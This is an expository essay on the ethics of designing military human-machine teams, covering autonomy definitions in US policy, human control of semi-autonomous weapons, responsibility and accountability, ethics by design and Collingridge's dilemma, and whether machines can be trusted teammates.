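# Ethics in the Design of Human-Machine Teams: Responsibility, Accountability and the Human Role in Lethal and Semi-Autonomous Decisions

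## What a human-machine team is and who decides what in it

A human-machine team is one or more people and one or more machines working together towards a shared objective. Armed forces use the term for groups in which the machines do part of the job unaided. For example, a robot may find its own way through a tunnel, or a ship's gun may track an incoming missile faster than a sailor could. Some of these jobs can kill people. The ethics of designing such teams concerns what the machine may do by itself, which people decide the rest, and who is accountable for the result.

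Van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues (2023), at the Dutch research organisation TNO, give roughly this definition in *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams*. They contrast the team with the older relation between a user and a tool. The armed drones the United States flew after the attacks of 11 September 2001 were tools in this sense, because a remote operator gave every instruction, including the order to release a weapon. Rickli, Mantellassi and Ladetto (2024) describe the same shift from tool to teammate in *What, Why and When?*, although Ladetto asks in the preface whether "team" is the right word for a group that includes a machine.

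Van Diggelen and colleagues give three main reasons why armed forces want machines that can act without a stream of instructions. Radio links fail because the robot is indoors or underground, or because the enemy jams the signal. Some fights, such as defence against a hypersonic missile, go too fast for a person at a remote control. And a swarm can contain more robots than an army has operators. Rickli and colleagues note that Ukraine was reportedly losing more than 10,000 drones a month in 2023, and that losses on that scale push armies towards large quantities of cheap unmanned systems. They add that armies want to keep their own soldiers out of the most lethal places and to relieve operators who have too many machines to supervise.

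Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the Pentagon wants a new four-star command for unmanned systems to reach initial operating capability by 1 October 2027. Its mission is to build such systems quickly, cheaply and at scale, but Congress must still authorise the command.

Each of the three reasons for autonomy also makes supervision hard. An operator who has lost the radio link cannot stop the machine. If the link works but there is too little warning, the operator cannot react in time. An operator in charge of a swarm could stop any one drone, but first has to notice which one is going wrong.

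### The base and the car bombs

Heijnen, Schoonderwoerd and colleagues illustrate these problems with a scenario from TNO in *A Socio-Technical Feedback Loop for Responsible Military AI Life-Cycles*. An urban base has been under attack for several months. The attackers load ordinary-looking cars with explosives, join the civilian traffic and accelerate as they near the gate. Buildings and staff are close by, so the guards have very little time to respond even when they recognise an attack. The base commander has therefore authorised remotely activated rapid-fire guns that can stop a light vehicle. The guns may hit bystanders because the site is too cramped to keep everyone out of the target zone. The human guard may also mistake a civilian car for an attacker's, or the reverse.

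The further details of this example are invented for illustration. A thousand cars pass the gate each day, or one about every 86 seconds if traffic is even around the clock. Nearly every driver is a civilian on an errand. A classifier, which is a program that has learned from examples to sort what its sensors pick up, labels some cars as threats. There is one weapon, and there are two operators. In the normal setting, the classifier labels cars, an operator selects a car to attack, and the weapon fires only at that car.

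### How much the machine does by itself

Automation usually means that a machine carries out steps that people have fixed in advance, such as lowering a barrier when a car crosses a sensor. *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* (Bode, 2025) defines autonomy as covering functions that a system can perform without human intervention, such as movement, intelligence analysis or targeting. Autonomy therefore describes individual functions rather than whole machines, so a robot may drive itself but still need a person's approval before it shoots.

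The line between automation and autonomy is blurry, since the barrier also works without human help. People tend to distinguish the two by how much the machine must interpret. Van Diggelen and colleagues give several naval examples: a guided torpedo carries out a choice its crew made at launch, a mine waits for a sound that matches a certain ship's acoustic signature, and an unmanned vessel attacks whatever it classifies as a threat. Somewhere along this series the machine starts to make the decision itself, and they think it takes expert judgement to say where. The classifier at the gate is close to the unmanned vessel in this series, because nobody has specified exactly what a car bomb looks like.

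For weapons, the definitions are a matter of policy, and they vary. No definition of a lethal autonomous weapon has international agreement, as the Congressional Research Service (2026) notes. The American definitions come from the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known by its number, Directive 3000.09. They date from January 2023, and newer wording may differ: in June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days. The 2023 text distinguishes:

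- **Autonomous weapon systems**, which after activation "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator".
- **Operator-supervised autonomous weapon systems**, a subclass of these, which let an operator step in and end an attack before the damage becomes unacceptable.
- **Semi-autonomous weapon systems**, which engage only the individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected.

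A weapon counts as semi-autonomous if a human operator selects its targets, which means deciding which particular target or group of targets to attack. The weapon may still search for potential targets, track and identify them, point them out to the operator, choose when to fire and steer itself to the target. At the gate, the classifier can do all the looking and the system is still semi-autonomous, as long as an operator chooses the target.

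Under the directive, a particular formation of enemy tanks is a specific target group, but a model of tank is only a general class, and choosing a class does not count as selecting a target. This distinction affects how the base's guns are classified in the TNO scenario, where they can fire "automatically" inside a set zone once a guard has given a prior order. A gun is semi-autonomous if the order is to fire on the grey van now turning towards the gate, but if the order is to fire on any car that the classifier labels as a threat in the next hour, the gun is an autonomous weapon by the American definition, even though a person gave the order.

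The category also depends on what the armed forces intend. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, points out that some weapons that could run fully autonomously count as semi-autonomous only because of doctrine and policy. Classifying the system at the gate therefore requires reading the standing orders as well as inspecting the hardware.

### In, on and out of the loop

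The terms "in the loop", "on the loop" and "out of the loop" describe much of the same subject from the human's side. The loop is the cycle of finding a target, deciding and firing, and the preposition shows the human's place in it.

| Human position | At the gate | Nearest category in Directive 3000.09 |
|---|---|---|
| In the loop | The weapon fires only if an operator approves the attack on that car | Semi-autonomous |
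| On the loop | The weapon picks a car and fires unless an operator stops it in time | Operator-supervised autonomous |
| Out of the loop | The weapon picks a car and fires, and the operators have no part after activation | Autonomous, without supervision |

The columns do not match exactly. An operator who selects a convoy of five vehicles makes one selection, but a semi-autonomous weapon may then carry out five attacks, which gives the operator less control than approving each shot.

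Bode's more serious complaint is that a human in the loop may have the formal power to approve or veto but little effect on what happens, because the arrangement ignores how people behave when they work with a machine. Many critics therefore ask for meaningful human control, under which people have the time, information and authority to make the morally significant decisions. Directive 3000.09 uses a different phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment". The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) notes that this phrase has lacked a clear definition. A draft that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished in June 2026 would spell out part of its meaning: human supervision, a way to intervene or stop the weapon, and records of the data and logic behind target selection.

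Bode also complains that talk of the loop draws attention to the last moments before the shot and away from everything that shaped them, including the preparation of the data.

### The chain of decisions behind a strike

Van Diggelen and colleagues cite an analysis that divides the process leading to an attack into 24 stages, from the political decision to go to war, through strategy and target selection, to the attack itself. Some writers compare this process to an iceberg because only the last few stages produce visible harm. Van Diggelen and colleagues conclude that "there is no single moral decision maker". They define a moral decision broadly, as any decision that affects human values, including decisions to hold back or to delegate.

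For the gate, a much shortened chain might look like this (again as an illustration):

1. A government sends troops to the city.
2. A defence ministry buys the weapon and the classifier.
3. Engineers choose the examples from which the classifier learns, and set how suspicious a car must look before it gets the label.
4. Testers and lawyers clear the system for use.
5. The base commander has it installed and draws the target zone.
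6. An operator selects a car.

Heijnen and colleagues group such decisions into three levels: whether the system is available at all, whether a commander deploys it, and how a guard uses it. People at each level know different things. The engineers in step 3 never see the grey van, and the operator who sees it probably doesn't know which vehicles were in the classifier's training data or how many of them were grey vans. A commander who refuses to install the weapon also makes a moral decision, since the attacks have already killed people and will probably continue.

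Step 3 deserves more attention than it usually gets, because the engineers' threshold largely determines which drivers face a life-or-death decision. With a thousand cars a day, operators who rely on the labels will hardly consider a car without one. This is one way to understand the argument in *Defining Autonomy*, from the American think tank CSIS, that software that fuses sensor data and selects targets should count as a weapon system in its own right, alongside the drone or missile that does the damage. The point applies even to software that isn't attached to a weapon. Van Diggelen and colleagues give the example of a system that sorts contacts into friendly and hostile, which may lead people further down the chain to use force.

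The chain of decisions also includes people outside the chain of command. The White House memorandum defines the chain of command as the "properly designated succession of individuals" through whom authority passes, and a contractor's engineers are not normally among them. These engineers shape the strike without giving or receiving a military order. The difficulty of assigning responsibility when many people contributed is known as the problem of many hands. Military organisations have dealt with this problem for centuries, but mostly among uniformed personnel.

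### What an attacker owes to civilians

Whoever makes these decisions must respect two duties that govern conduct in war. Distinction is the duty to attack only military targets. Proportionality is the duty not to cause civilian harm that would be excessive relative to the expected military advantage. Both apply whether or not the war itself is just.

The car bombers exploit the duty of distinction by hiding among the people it protects. If the classifier labels a civilian's delivery van as a threat and the operator agrees, the weapon will fire on a civilian. Even when the label is correct, firing may be disproportionate, because the car bomb may be passing a bus queue when it enters the target zone. The label "threat" helps with distinction at best, and it carries no information about who is standing nearby.

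Applying the two duties is hard for people as well. Van Diggelen and colleagues retell a case from a US colonel who fought in Afghanistan. Taliban fighters are shooting from the roof of a small apartment building, and nobody knows whether there are families inside. The soldiers can destroy the building, approach and target the fighters directly, or withdraw. Van Diggelen and colleagues think that distinction and proportionality offer little guidance here. That seems slightly harsh, since soldiers can at least tell from the principles what they need to find out. But the principles include no rule for weighing a risk to one's own troops against a risk to civilians who may not be there, and a design team cannot look one up either.

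### Three meanings of "responsible"

Suppose the operator selects a labelled van, the weapon fires, and the van turns out to have been carrying only bread. People will ask who is responsible, and they may mean different things by "responsible".

A person is morally responsible for an action if it is appropriate to praise or blame them for it. The operator's responsibility depends on things like what the screen showed and how long they had to look at it. Accountability is the duty to explain one's conduct to others who can judge it and impose consequences. The base commander can have this duty even if nobody on the base did anything blameworthy. Legal liability is exposure to punishment or a claim for compensation under a particular law. Liability and blame can each exist without the other. A ministry might owe the baker's family money even though no individual was at fault, and an engineer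 might deserve blame for careless work that broke no law.

Official texts often don't separate these meanings. The ethical principles in the Department of Defense directive refer to personnel "remaining responsible" for the development, deployment and use of AI. The White House memorandum makes commanders "responsible and accountable" for protecting privacy and civil liberties. Neither document includes either word in its list of definitions. The difference has practical consequences for the people who design the system at the gate. A log of what the classifier displayed and what the operator pressed would help an investigator hold someone to account, but it would not have given the operator the extra seconds that might make blame fair.

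## Why ethical questions belong in design, and what is said against it

An operator at the gate who needs more seconds to judge a van can usually get them only from people who worked on the system earlier, for instance by putting the camera further up the road. In ethics by design, a team therefore treats ethical demands as requirements from the first definition of a system onward. *Towards Responsible Autonomy* (Chavannes and Arkhipov-Goyal, 2019) makes this the "fundamental principle" of its advice to the Dutch army. Chavannes and Arkhipov-Goyal wrote it for the Hague Centre for Strategic Studies (HCSS), a think tank, and the Dutch defence ministry paid for the work. They want ethics considered when an army decides what a system is for, and again during design, validation, manufacture and testing, instead of only once soldiers operate it.

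Governments have since picked up the phrase. HCSS became the secretariat of a Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, according to the UN's disarmament office (UNODA, 2025). The commission called its report *Responsible by Design* (2025). In a document on the website of Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the states at a 2026 summit on military AI acknowledge the report and its emphasis on responsibility by design with the words "take note", which in diplomatic language commit them to nothing.

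People give several reasons for starting early, and some are much better than others.

### What the operator inherits

Chavannes and Arkhipov-Goyal argue that a kill switch does not by itself put an operator in control, though many people assume it does. Whether an operator can intervene depends on how fast the machine works, what information the operator has, and how long the machine takes to respond to a command. Designers largely settle these before the operator arrives. Van Diggelen and colleagues warn that if designers settle them badly, the operator becomes a scapegoat for faults in the design. Madeleine Elish calls a person in this position a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

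Owen Daniels and Brian Williams, of the American Institute for Defense Analyses, reach a similar conclusion from the law in War on the Rocks' *Day Zero Ethics for Military AI*. Their argument has three steps:

1. The law of war requires soldiers to treat a person of unknown status as a civilian.
2. A machine that cannot tell who someone is would therefore have to check with a human before doing anything that might cause that person disproportionate harm.
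3. So developers need to know, before they build anything, how long the machine takes to get from decision to action, and they need to leave enough time in between for a person to review the decision.

Daniels and Williams want this work to start well before Milestone A, when the Pentagon approves a programme to mature its technology, and to be repeated at every later stage. They call this approach "early and often".

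Daniels and Williams's test case was an unarmed reconnaissance system that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, was developing to move ahead of a patrol in a city and pick out possible threats. Academics, philosophers, lawyers and military experts examined its components from the start. Daniels and Williams describe how this group worked but don't compare the result with a programme that brought in ethicists late. The case therefore shows that early analysis is feasible, but not how much it improves a system.

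Still, the argument hardly needs an experiment, because no operator can see what the camera doesn't capture, or stop a weapon that takes longer to respond than the bullet takes to arrive. But the argument is limited, because later decisions can ruin a good design. For example, a commander who puts one operator in charge of ten gates takes away whatever time the designers set aside.

### What a late change costs

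The next argument is about money. Stecklein and colleagues at NASA estimated what it costs to fix an error in a system's requirements, depending on when engineers find it. If the repair costs 1 unit while they are still writing the requirements, it costs:

- 3 to 8 units during design
- 7 to 16 during manufacture
- 21 to 78 during testing
- 29 to more than 1,500 once the system is in operation

If the same holds for ethical mistakes, a ministry that postpones ethical questions often won't be able to afford to act on the answers.

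Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016), in *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, doubt that this pattern is general. They analysed records from 171 software projects between 2006 and 2014, in which developers had logged how long each defect took to fix. In nearly every comparison, late repairs did not take significantly longer than early ones. The median requirements error took 13 minutes to fix in a requirements review and 24 minutes in a system test, but the difference was not statistically significant. They also traced the popular belief that delay makes repairs far more costly through the literature. Most citations led to a single 1981 textbook and its related works, and the underlying data were often no longer available.

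This seriously weakens the cost argument as people usually state it. But the median project in the sample lasted 61 days, and the median team had six people. The teams were writing software, and the latest repairs in the published comparisons were made during acceptance tests, before the product went into ordinary use. A gun with a sensor mast, a classifier and a safety case is a different sort of project. Menzies and colleagues also mention a missile defence system with a million lines of code, where the cost of repairs rose only slowly during coding and testing. The software engineer Barry Boehm attributed this to a process that removed architectural risks early on. If Boehm was right, a flat cost curve can result from early work.

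So the cost argument is good for hardware, architecture and anything that requires fresh testing, but weak for the wording on a screen. Addressing ethics early also has costs. Daniels and Williams admit that it may need new staff and paperwork, and may force developers to change how they work.

### Moral choices that designers make anyway

Another reason to begin early is that designers make moral choices whether or not anyone asks them to. *The Ethics of Acquiring Disruptive Technologies* (Pfaff, 2020) describes software that some American units in Iraq used to pick the safest convoy routes, based on reports of attacks and other incidents. Convoys had stopped using one especially dangerous road, so nobody had recorded a recent attack there, and the software rated it safe. It recommended the road to a convoy, and American soldiers died in the attack that followed. Whoever decided that few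 recent attacks meant low risk was making a decision about soldiers' lives, probably without seeing it that way.

*Faster, not wiser* (Moffett, 2026) describes a more recent case. On 6 July 2026, a group of Russian drones flew to Zaporizhzhia in Ukraine without operator control. Their developers had trained them to target fuel canisters, and some were near a petrol station. One drone miscalculated its flight path and exploded beside three civilians running for shelter, killing all three. Moffett thinks that treating every fuel canister as a target is probably a war crime. The drone was flying towards a place full of civilians because of its training data, though the immediate cause of the deaths was a navigation error.

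Thresholds work in the same way. Suppose, for illustration, that engineers can choose between two settings for the gate's classifier. The sensitive setting labels 20 of the day's thousand cars as threats and would catch 95 of every 100 car bombs. The strict setting labels 5 cars and would catch 80. Compared with the strict setting, the sensitive one puts about 15 more drivers a day, nearly all of them innocent, in front of an operator with a gun, but misses 15 fewer bombs in every hundred. No setting is neutral, and if nobody discusses the choice, the system will ship with the first value an engineer entered.

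I don't think anyone can seriously dispute that designers make such choices, but it doesn't follow that they are the right people to make them. The base commander or the ministry could choose the threshold, provided the engineers tell them it exists and what it does.

The law also supports early review. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires states that have joined the protocol to check whether a new weapon would be unlawful while they are studying or developing it, as well as when they buy it. A ministry that first checks on delivery is therefore acting later than the protocol requires. However, this duty covers only whether the weapon is lawful, which is a much narrower question than whether anyone should build it.

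### Collingridge's dilemma

The best-known difficulty with addressing ethical questions during design comes from David Collingridge's book *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Collingridge wrote, "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen" (quoted in Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?*, 2012). By the time the need is obvious, he added, change has become expensive, difficult and slow.

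In *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, Croy (1996) sets this out as a formal argument. To avoid a technology's harmful effects, people must know that it has or will have them, and they must be able to change it. Early on, they can change it but don't know what to change, and by the time they know, change is no longer feasible. Since every technology is at one of these two stages, control always fails. Collingridge's example was the car. In 1908 people could easily have altered its design, but nobody could foresee air pollution or the trouble with lead in petrol. Today everyone knows about these harms, but whole societies are organized around the car.

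Changing a technology late is hard for political as well as technical reasons. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, in the UCLA Law Review, argues that groups form around a technology and acquire an interest in keeping it. For a weapon, these might be the contractor, the units that have trained on it and the officers who argued for buying it.

The dilemma both supports and weakens the case for ethics by design. Its second half, that late change is difficult, is the cost argument again with politics added. Its first half, however, implies that an early ethics team will be guessing.

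Collingridge's own answer was to make decisions that are easy to correct. He calls a decision "corrigible" if people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, and if the mistake does little damage before they correct it. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, point out that he also recommended several strategies that later writers tend to neglect, such as keeping a range of technical options open and choosing systems whose performance doesn't suffer much from errors.

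Croy objects that corrigibility costs money. A developer can't spend the whole budget on detecting and correcting errors, and needs some idea of how bad the errors will be to decide how much to spend. Collingridge had said that such predictions were impossible early on, but his advice seems to depend on them. Croy answers that ignorance is a matter of degree. People in 1990 couldn't foresee everything about electric cars, but they could foresee far more than people in 1908 could about cars in general.

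That seems right, and the gate is closer to the electric car. The engineers already know that classifiers raise false alarms, bystanders walk past, and people make mistakes in a hurry, but they can't know what the attackers will do once the weapon is in place.

### A refusal option, early and late

An operator at the gate can already refuse by not selecting a car, but the second operator can't tell whether their colleague has rejected the label or hasn't noticed it, and may select the same car. The only alternative to shooting is to let a car that may carry a bomb drive on. A proper refusal option would clear the label from both screens, close a steel barrier across the road and record the decision.

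The following comparison uses numbers invented for illustration. A labelled car approaches at 15 metres per second (54 km/h). The weapon must fire while the car is at least 30 metres from the gate. Classifying the car, displaying it and aiming take 2 seconds in total. In trials, operators need 5 seconds to look at the car and the pavement around it and decide.

| | Planned from the start | Added afterwards |
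|---|---|---|
| Camera picks up the car at | 180 m | 105 m |
| Time until the last moment to fire | 10 s | 5 s |
| Time left for the operator | 8 s | 3 s |
| Time the operator needs | 5 s | 5 s |

In the first case, the team knew that operators needed 5 seconds to decide when it chose where to put the camera. It also laid foundations and power for the barrier. In the second case, the weapon and interface already exist when somebody asks for a way to refuse. A programmer can add the button in a week, which fits what Menzies and colleagues found about small software projects. But operators have only 3 seconds to make a decision that takes 5. To gain 2 seconds, the engineers have to detect cars 30 metres earlier, which requires a new mast, new training images from the new position and another round of tests. Until they finish, the base has a refusal button that operators can rarely use well,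 and an investigator may later ask why nobody pressed it.

If the attackers notice the weapon and start approaching at 25 metres per second, the time until the last moment to fire falls to 6 seconds even in the planned version, and the operator gets 4 of them. The operator is still too rushed, even though the early team did everything right. The cheapest remedy may be staggered concrete blocks, which don't have to be planned years ahead. They would force every car down to 5 metres per second and leave the operator 28 seconds.

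### When the world changes after delivery

A general objection to ethics by design is that uses and values shift once a system is in the field, so the early analysis goes out of date. The faster cars are one example, and the convoy software is another. The software went wrong because drivers sensibly changed their routes, which changed what the data meant.

Supporters reply that they meant ethical work to be repeated, not done once. Daniels and Williams compare it to a spiral of testing, prototyping and review. Chavannes and Arkhipov-Goyal want risk assessment to continue throughout a system's life, since even routine maintenance or a software update may change what it does. They include the end of that life, when an army may sell the system or its parts to a buyer who intends to use them differently.

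This is a good reply if somebody still has the money and authority to act on the reviews after delivery. The early team can make that person's job easier by leaving good records, adjustable settings and some time to spare, much as Collingridge advised. But adjustable settings that let a careful commander raise the classifier's threshold also let a frightened one lower it later.

### Making a bad weapon respectable

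Some critics worry that ethical work will make weapons that nobody should build seem respectable. Pfaff agrees that if using a weapon is wrong in every context, the only proper response is to work for an international ban, not to develop it more carefully. But he doesn't think the objections to military AI show that it is wrong in this way. Van Diggelen and colleagues allow for the design process itself to lead to a ban. A team that lists the conditions under which a system would be morally acceptable may find that there are none, which they say amounts to banning it.

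Ethics by design can in principle end in a refusal to build, but it may not do so in practice. Genus and Stirling complain that "responsible innovation", a related movement in civilian research policy, risks focusing more on how to follow a path already chosen than on which path to choose. For example, a team contracted to design a gun for responsible use is unlikely to report that the base should first try slowing traffic with concrete blocks. Companies also have a commercial incentive to sound ethical. The Carnegie Council, introducing a podcast with the political theorist Elke Schwarz, describes how technology executives and investors use "virtuous" language about defending democracy while their industry relies on continuing conflict to test and improve its weapons.

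I would take the reply seriously only if the ethics team reports to someone who can cancel the programme and starts work before the contractor has been promised a sale. Otherwise, the team could in theory find that no conditions are acceptable, but no one will ever be in a position to say so.

### Compliance in place of judgement

Schwarz (2026) raises a deeper objection in *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI*. Schwarz calls efforts to achieve responsibility by design "important initiatives", but finds that they largely centre on legal compliance. Because lawful conduct isn't always ethical, the label "responsible AI" risks "hollowing out what it means to think ethically". Schwarz wants people to ask whether their present actions are likely to lead to a more violent future. Schwarz knows the approach well, having been one of the outside experts who checked the HCSS report.

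*On the new demise of ethics* (Schwarz, 2025) makes the fuller argument. It says that just war principles and humanitarian law were meant to make people think carefully about particular circumstances, not to serve as a checklist. When engineers translate ethics into a procedure, they focus on problems that have solutions and turn away from those that don't, such as how many innocent people an army may kill to reach a goal. It also argues that the speed of AI leaves no room for deliberation, and that a system that presents a person as a target-object has already begun to dehumanise them. *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026), from DKI APCSS, a Pentagon study centre in Hawaii, makes the related point that "Traceability is not Accountability". Even a perfect log of the shooting at the gate doesn't oblige anyone to answer for it.

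Some of this criticism applies to ethics by design done badly more than to the idea itself. Daniels and Williams, for example, want developers to keep a plain-language record of legal and ethical concerns. A team could use that record to think through the concerns, or could fill it in as a formality. The refusal option at the gate is a technical requirement that exists to let a person judge.

Schwarz could fairly answer that nobody deliberates in 5 seconds. An operator can notice a bus queue behind the van in that time, but can't consider whether the base should have the gun at all. Yet this is also the best reason to do ethics during design, since the only time to deliberate is in the months before anyone builds the weapon. Schwarz is right about a design team that may ask only whether the weapon complies with the law, but a team that may also ask whether it will make the city more violent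 is doing much of what Schwarz wants.

### Institutions and incentives

The last objection is that the artefact matters less than the organisation around it. In an interview with the Carnegie Council, the researcher Heather Roff stresses that people use these systems inside institutions and bureaucracies, which give them incentives to use the systems or not. If an operator at the gate refuses to fire on twenty labelled vans and all of them turn out to be harmless, probably nobody will mention it, but if the operator refuses again and the twenty-first van is a bomb, there will be an inquiry. An operator who understands this will refuse less often than they should, however well the designers placed the button and the camera.

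Supporters of considering ethics early in design now say their approach covers the organisation too. The Australian Department of Defence (2025) describes the core idea of *Responsible by Design* as building ethical and legal compliance into a system from the earliest stage of development and throughout its life, and into the institutions around it. Chavannes and Arkhipov-Goyal similarly call for shared accountability among everyone involved, and for contracts that settle who is responsible for accidents and misuse.

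Defining "design" this broadly means accepting most of the objection. Engineers can reserve 8 seconds for the operator, but only the armed forces can decide how to treat an operator who used those seconds to refuse and turned out to be wrong. Early work is therefore necessary but not sufficient. It is needed mainly for things that are very hard to change later, such as the position of the sensors, the time the weapon takes to stop and the examples used to train the classifier. The operator's fear of an inquiry needs attention for as long as the weapon is in service.

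## Whether a machine can be a teammate

Designers who reserve 8 seconds for an operator also have to decide what role the classifier at the gate plays. If it is a tool, the operator reads it as a driver reads a speedometer. If it is a subordinate, the operator gives it a job and supervises it. A teammate would share the job, and it and the operator would adjust to each other. The classifier may instead be more like a guard dog, whose handler has to know its habits and decide when to release it. Each role leads to a different screen design, training course and view of who is to blame when the weapon hits a bread van.

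Tong (2026), in *From Augmentation to Symbiosis*, traces the dispute over whether a machine can be a teammate back 60 years to J. C. R. Licklider, who imagined the computer as a colleague, and Douglas Engelbart, who wanted it to be a tool for extending human intellect. The usual definition of a human-machine team doesn't settle the dispute, because a ship's crew and its radar would also meet it.

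### What teammates owe each other

Greenberg and Marble (2023), in *Foundational concepts in person-machine teaming*, start from a definition used in psychology, in which a team is a group of people who each have a particular role, depend on and adapt to one another, and work towards a goal they all value.

The classifier has a role and the operators depend on it, but it is more doubtful that it shares their goal. The operators want nobody to die at the gate, whereas the engineers trained the classifier to reproduce the labels in a set of examples. That serves the operators' goal only as long as the cars resemble the examples. If the attackers switch to ambulances, a human lookout will start to worry about ambulances, but the classifier will keep classifying vehicles the same way until someone retrains it.

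Teammates also make commitments. In a weak sense, this means sticking to an announced course of action so that others can plan around it, and a machine may do this better than most people. But a guard who promises to watch the left lane and then wanders off also wrongs a colleague, which a camera does not do when it malfunctions.

Greenberg and Marble put most weight on vulnerability, or being open to harm. The people at the gate may lose their lives, friends or careers, but a machine has nothing to lose, so punishment doesn't deter it. Vulnerability also matters for answerability. The system can print a log, and a language model could attach an apology, but Greenberg and Marble think an apology is just a way of getting what one wants unless whoever makes it can also stop the failure from happening again.

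People still treat machines as teammates to some extent. Greenberg and Marble describe an experiment by Walliser and colleagues in which participants worked with either a person or an autonomous system. Some collaborated with their partner, while others directed it like a tool. Those who collaborated sent more messages about the task, and participants sent as many of these to the machine as to the person. But they sent acknowledgements and messages about performance only to people.

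Some philosophers think that being a good colleague is mostly a matter of behaving like one, and a robot can do much of that. In *Do We Collaborate With What We Design?* (2023), Katie Evans, Scott Robbins and Joanna Bryson disagree, arguing that collaboration assumes partners of similar status and that respect for human dignity may require a sharp line between real and false peers. The narrower point that matters for the gate is that a machine can meet the conditions that concern behaviour, such as having a role and being predictable, but not those that depend on having something at stake. Calling it a teammate is fairly harmless until someone concludes that it will look out for the operator or can share the blame.

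### Trust and reliance

Relying on something means acting on the expectation that it will work. Trust between people involves more. Greenberg and Marble quote a standard definition, in which trusting someone means being willing to be vulnerable to what they do, whether or not one can monitor or control them. For example, a guard relies on the barrier's motor and trusts the colleague covering the other lane.

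People base their trust in a colleague on ability, goodwill and integrity. One poor performance does little damage to trust that rests mainly on goodwill or integrity. Greenberg and Marble argue that machines have neither quality, except what they inherit from their designers. That leaves ability, which for a machine means predictable performance. They therefore recommend that engineers stop trying to "calibrate trust" and instead compare how reliable people think a machine is with how reliable it has proved to be.

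This is clearer because reliability belongs to particular functions. The sensitive setting in the earlier illustration misses few bombs but labels 20 cars a day. If the attackers send one bomb a month, the classifier produces about 600 labels for each bomb. An operator should rely on it heavily to notice a bomb, but hardly at all on any particular label being correct. Asking whether the operator trusts the system would mix up these two kinds of reliance.

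Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, keeps the word "trust" but divides it into performance trust and moral trust, following the psychologists Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman, who found that people use the word for four qualities. Performance trust covers being reliable and capable, and moral trust covers being sincere and ethical. A weapon might find and hit vehicles very reliably without accounting for the civilians beside them. Another might strike less reliably because its designers made it hold fire when people are close, and Wood thinks this could make it the more ethical system. Wood admits that calling a machine ethical is awkward. It seems better to say that the operator relies on the weapon to hold fire and trusts the people who designed it to do so.

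Greenberg and Marble compare how engineers treat such words to lossy compression, which shrinks a file by discarding detail. Engineers need a definition they can build towards, so they replace "vulnerability" with "risk", to which they can assign a probability. They keep superficial features such as a voice or eye contact, which lead people to expect abilities that the machine doesn't have. Research can go wrong in the same way. In one study, participants reported more trust in a robot that they had controlled themselves. But if trust means accepting vulnerability whether or not one has control, it is unclear what the study measured.

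### Supervising a machine or teaming up with it

The strongest arguments for the team model start from the failures of supervision. Tsamados, Floridi and Taddeo (2024), in *Human control of AI systems*, describe supervisory control as modelled on a boss and a subordinate: the human sets goals, monitors the machine and steps in when something goes wrong. They list several ways in which this breaks down:

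- Supervisors who have little to do lose track of the situation. The American Patriot missile system has fired on friendly forces and reported targets that weren't there. An army investigation found that its operators commonly lost awareness of the aircraft they were tracking.
- The operators' skills then decline, so they intervene badly, and the organisation responds by automating more.
- A fixed division of tasks stops fitting when circumstances change.
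- A long run of good performance leads operators to accept the machine's output uncritically, a tendency known as automation bias.

Tsamados and colleagues think that foundation models, large AI models trained on vast amounts of data and usable for many tasks, make all this worse. These models work too fast for a person to follow, and they can respond differently to the same input, so a supervisor doesn't know what normal behaviour looks like. Supervision also only lets people correct the system after something has gone wrong, which Tsamados and colleagues call negative control. They want positive control, in which people shape what the system does throughout.

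This requires people and machines to share a picture of the task, their roles and each other's limits, and to tell each other when something changes. They must also be able to commit to a course of action, and they need conventions, which develop as they work together repeatedly. At the gate, the classifier might warn that rain is degrading its camera, and an operator might tell it that Thursday is market day, so there will be many more vans. The system might also commit to not changing a label during the operator's last 3 seconds.

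On practical grounds, Johnson and Vera (2019) argue that technology built without attention to teamwork can end up needing more people, training and expertise. They note that some American defence investments in autonomy raised operating costs when they should have lowered them.

However, the failure of supervision doesn't show that teaming works. If a model is too unpredictable to supervise, it will also be hard to establish a shared understanding of the task with it, and Tsamados and colleagues concede that this is probably the hardest of their four requirements. They also cite a review of 76 empirical studies of human-machine teams, nearly all of which used laboratory simulations and computer games. Researchers have mostly studied how to improve teams' performance and have given much less attention to whether people stay in control or the team obeys the law.

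Treating a machine as a teammate also creates dangers. Operators may defer to it as they would to an experienced colleague, even though it lacks a colleague's fear of being wrong. Members of a human team can divide the blame for a mistake among themselves, but if one member is a machine, its share either disappears or falls on whichever person was nearest.

Tsamados and colleagues reserve the term "human-machine teaming" for groups that reallocate tasks while they work. The operators and the classifier at the gate are not a team by that standard, because the classifier always labels and an operator always chooses. This fixed division of tasks may be an advantage, since anyone can state in advance who decides what.

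### Whether people and machines do better together

People often defend the team model by saying that humans and machines have complementary strengths, so together they will outperform either alone. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone tested this in a 2024 meta-analysis. According to MIT Sloan's *Humans and AI* (2024), they pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023, each of which compared people alone, AI alone and the two together.

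They measured the differences with Hedges' *g*, which is roughly the gap between two average scores divided by the standard deviation. People and AI together did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23).

The result depended heavily on who was better to begin with, as *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports. If the people were better, adding the AI helped (*g* = 0.46). If the AI was better, adding people made things worse (*g* = −0.54). MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together* gives an example of each:

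| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

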